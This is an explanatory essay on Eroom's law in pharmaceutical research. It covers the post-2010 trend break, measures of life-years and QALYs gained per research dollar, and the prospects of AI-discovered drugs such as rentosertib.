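Good disease models also fall out of use once they have led to effective drugs. Animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure predicted human results well, so researchers used them to find effective treatments. Those drugs became cheap generics, and companies lost interest in the diseases. The models still in commercial use are disproportionately those that predict human results poorly. Companies also have little incentive to improve them, since competitors can copy a drug's target as soon as early trial results come out. This would explain why much faster screening did not make research more productive. The evidence is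 mostly indirect, however, because there is no record of how well the industry's models predicted human results in each decade.

### The turn after 2010

The decline stopped around 2010. Michael Ringel and colleagues reported in 2020 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had begun to rise. Scannell accepts a modest rise in his essay, but he told Lubroth that the ratio has "bumped around flat" since 2010. In *Talking About Eroom's Law*, a blog post with data to 2024, tlint101 finds about 0.4 drugs per billion dollars in 2012–15 and a slight rise since the late 2010s.

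Approvals have clearly increased. SCI's *The FDA approved these 46 new drugs in 2025* lists 50, 37, 55, 50 and 46 new drugs approved by the FDA in 2021 through 2025, an average of 48 a year. The industry spends roughly $120 billion a year on research, which gives 0.4 new drugs per billion dollars, or about 0.5 per billion in 2010 dollars, compared with 0.46 in 2010.

If the old trend had continued, the number of new drugs per dollar of research would have fallen by another factor of three by 2025. Instead, it went from falling 7.4 per cent a year to staying roughly level, which is a trend break. The change can't be expressed as a number of years ahead of the old trend because, as with AIDS deaths, the metric had been getting worse.

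Ringel and colleagues link the change partly to genetics. When a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can identify the right patients and build a laboratory model that behaves like the human illness. Such diseases are often rare, so the average new drug now has fewer eligible patients. Half of the drugs approved in 2025 were for rare diseases, which the FDA defines as affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. Some of the recovery therefore reflects a move to smaller groups of patients, and it would look smaller if measured by the number of people helped.

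### Years of life saved per clinical trial

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, look for similar declines across the economy. They treat the growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity. If growth stays steady while the number of researchers rises, productivity must be falling. By this definition, the linear rise in record life expectancy also implies falling productivity if medical research was expanding.

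For cancer, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity as the years of life saved by falling death rates divided by the number of published clinical trials. Each trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985 and just over one in 2006, a decline of nearly 10 per cent a year, though productivity had risen substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s. Van Reenen (2017), one of the economists behind the paper, gives a rate of decline of about 5 per cent a year for cancer and heart disease, similar to the rate for crop yields.

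This metric is closer to what patients want than a count of drugs, but it measures research less directly. Cancer deaths also fall when people stop smoking or doctors find tumours earlier. A trial may save lives long after its publication, and academics may be publishing more small trials. The result supports Eroom's law but is not a precise measure of the same thing.

### Weighting drugs by the health they add

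A count of approvals gives a cure for hepatitis C the same weight as a minor variant of an existing drug. Suppose companies launch 20 drugs in a year, and one adds a million years of healthy life while each of the others adds 10,000. Without the best drug, the count would fall by 5 per cent and the total health gain by 84 per cent.

In a 2015 dissertation, Kristopher Hult of the University of Chicago tried to measure the health benefits of new drugs rather than just count them. According to Feyman's *Is Pharmaceutical Productivity In Decline?*, Hult combined the number of people using a drug, the share who take it as prescribed, and its benefit in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Measured this way, research productivity rose by about 30 per cent between 1980 and 2009, whereas under Eroom's law it would have fallen by 89 per cent.

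The weighting explains only part of that difference. Feyman also reports that the health value of drugs, before dividing by research spending, was a little over three times its 1980 level. Together the two figures imply that spending grew about two and a half times, but under Eroom's law, with approvals level, it would have grown about ninefold. Hult was probably measuring spending differently. If the health value tripled and spending rose ninefold, productivity fell by two-thirds. So weighting by health removes much of the decline, but whether it removes all of the decline depends on which spending figures are right.

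Improvements to existing drugs produced nearly half of the health gains in the 2000s, according to ITIF's *The Value of Follow-On Biopharma Innovation for Health Outcomes and Economic Growth* (2025). A count of new ingredients per dollar of research leaves out new doses, new uses and most new combinations, but includes the money spent on them. For the first ten drugs selected for US Medicare price negotiations, 61 per cent of spending on clinical studies came after the first approval. These drugs are unusually successful, so the average share is probably lower.

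Hult expected fewer new ingredients to lead to fewer improvements later, and projected that productivity would drop to 78 per cent of its 1980 level. Testing that projection would require good estimates of recent drugs' health effects. Healthcare Economist's *A Decade of Health Innovation* (2023) took such estimates from published cost-effectiveness studies of drugs approved between 2011 and 2021. But doctors can take decades to learn how best to use a drug, so any early estimate is provisional.

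### How breakthroughs continue while productivity falls

Eroom's law concerns the cost of developing drugs and doesn't imply that breakthroughs become rarer. If one new drug in 20 is a breakthrough and the FDA approves 30 a year, patients get three breakthroughs every two years, whether each drug costs $20 million or $2 billion to develop. The industry maintained the number of new drugs by spending more.

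A breakthrough can also lower later research productivity. Drugs now cure nearly all treated hepatitis C patients, so a company would be better off working on a disease with no good treatment, where it is more likely to fail.

The usual count of new drugs also leaves out some of the largest successes. SCI notes that the FDA's list of 46 drugs for 2025 excludes vaccines and cell and gene therapies, which a different part of the agency approves. Including them raises the total to 58. Even if the COVID-19 vaccines were counted, they would add only a few approvals, however many lives they saved.

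### Drugs found with AI

The most advanced test of a drug designed with generative AI is under way. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Insilico used AI to choose the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The company's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes the drug as potentially the first TNIK inhibitor of its kind.

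In an earlier 12-week trial with 71 patients in China, the volume of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres with a placebo. That is encouraging for a disease that normally gets worse, but each group had fewer than 20 patients. If the Phase 3 trial goes well, its lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years.

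Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) examined how molecules discovered with AI had fared in clinical trials up to the end of 2023. In Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 80 to 90 per cent succeeded, well above the historical average. In Phase 2, where researchers first look for a benefit to patients, about 40 per cent succeeded, which is close to the usual rate, although the sample was very small. These results are consistent with AI having so far improved the chemistry of drugs more than the choice of biological process to target.

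A rough calculation shows why that choice matters more. Suppose a third of the cost of each approved drug is spent before human trials. If AI halved that spending, the industry would get 20 per cent more drugs per dollar, enough to offset a little over two years of Eroom's law. If better predictions instead doubled the share of drugs that succeed in people from 10 to 20 per cent, drugs per dollar would nearly double, offsetting almost nine years.

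In his essay, Scannell expects AI to have a modest effect in the near term, because data on poorly understood diseases are bad. He told Lubroth that feeding AI such data "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He is more hopeful about companies that begin with human data and use AI to build better models of disease. He compares AI to electric power, which changed factories little until owners rebuilt them around it over 20 or 30 years. Past tools left success rates flat, which is a reason for caution, but those tools mostly increased the number of compounds tested. AI that predicted results in patients could have a much larger effect.

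Approval of rentosertib would show that AI can help find a useful drug, but it would add only one to a yearly count of about 48. If approvals arrive independently at that average rate, the count would vary by about seven from year to year by chance, much as it has since 2021. If real spending stayed the same, a five-year average of about 57 approvals would be hard to explain by chance, and an average of 95 would double the number of drugs per dollar and reverse nine years of Eroom's law. The rise would be a trend break in medicine, and not just in approvals, only if the health gained per dollar also rose.
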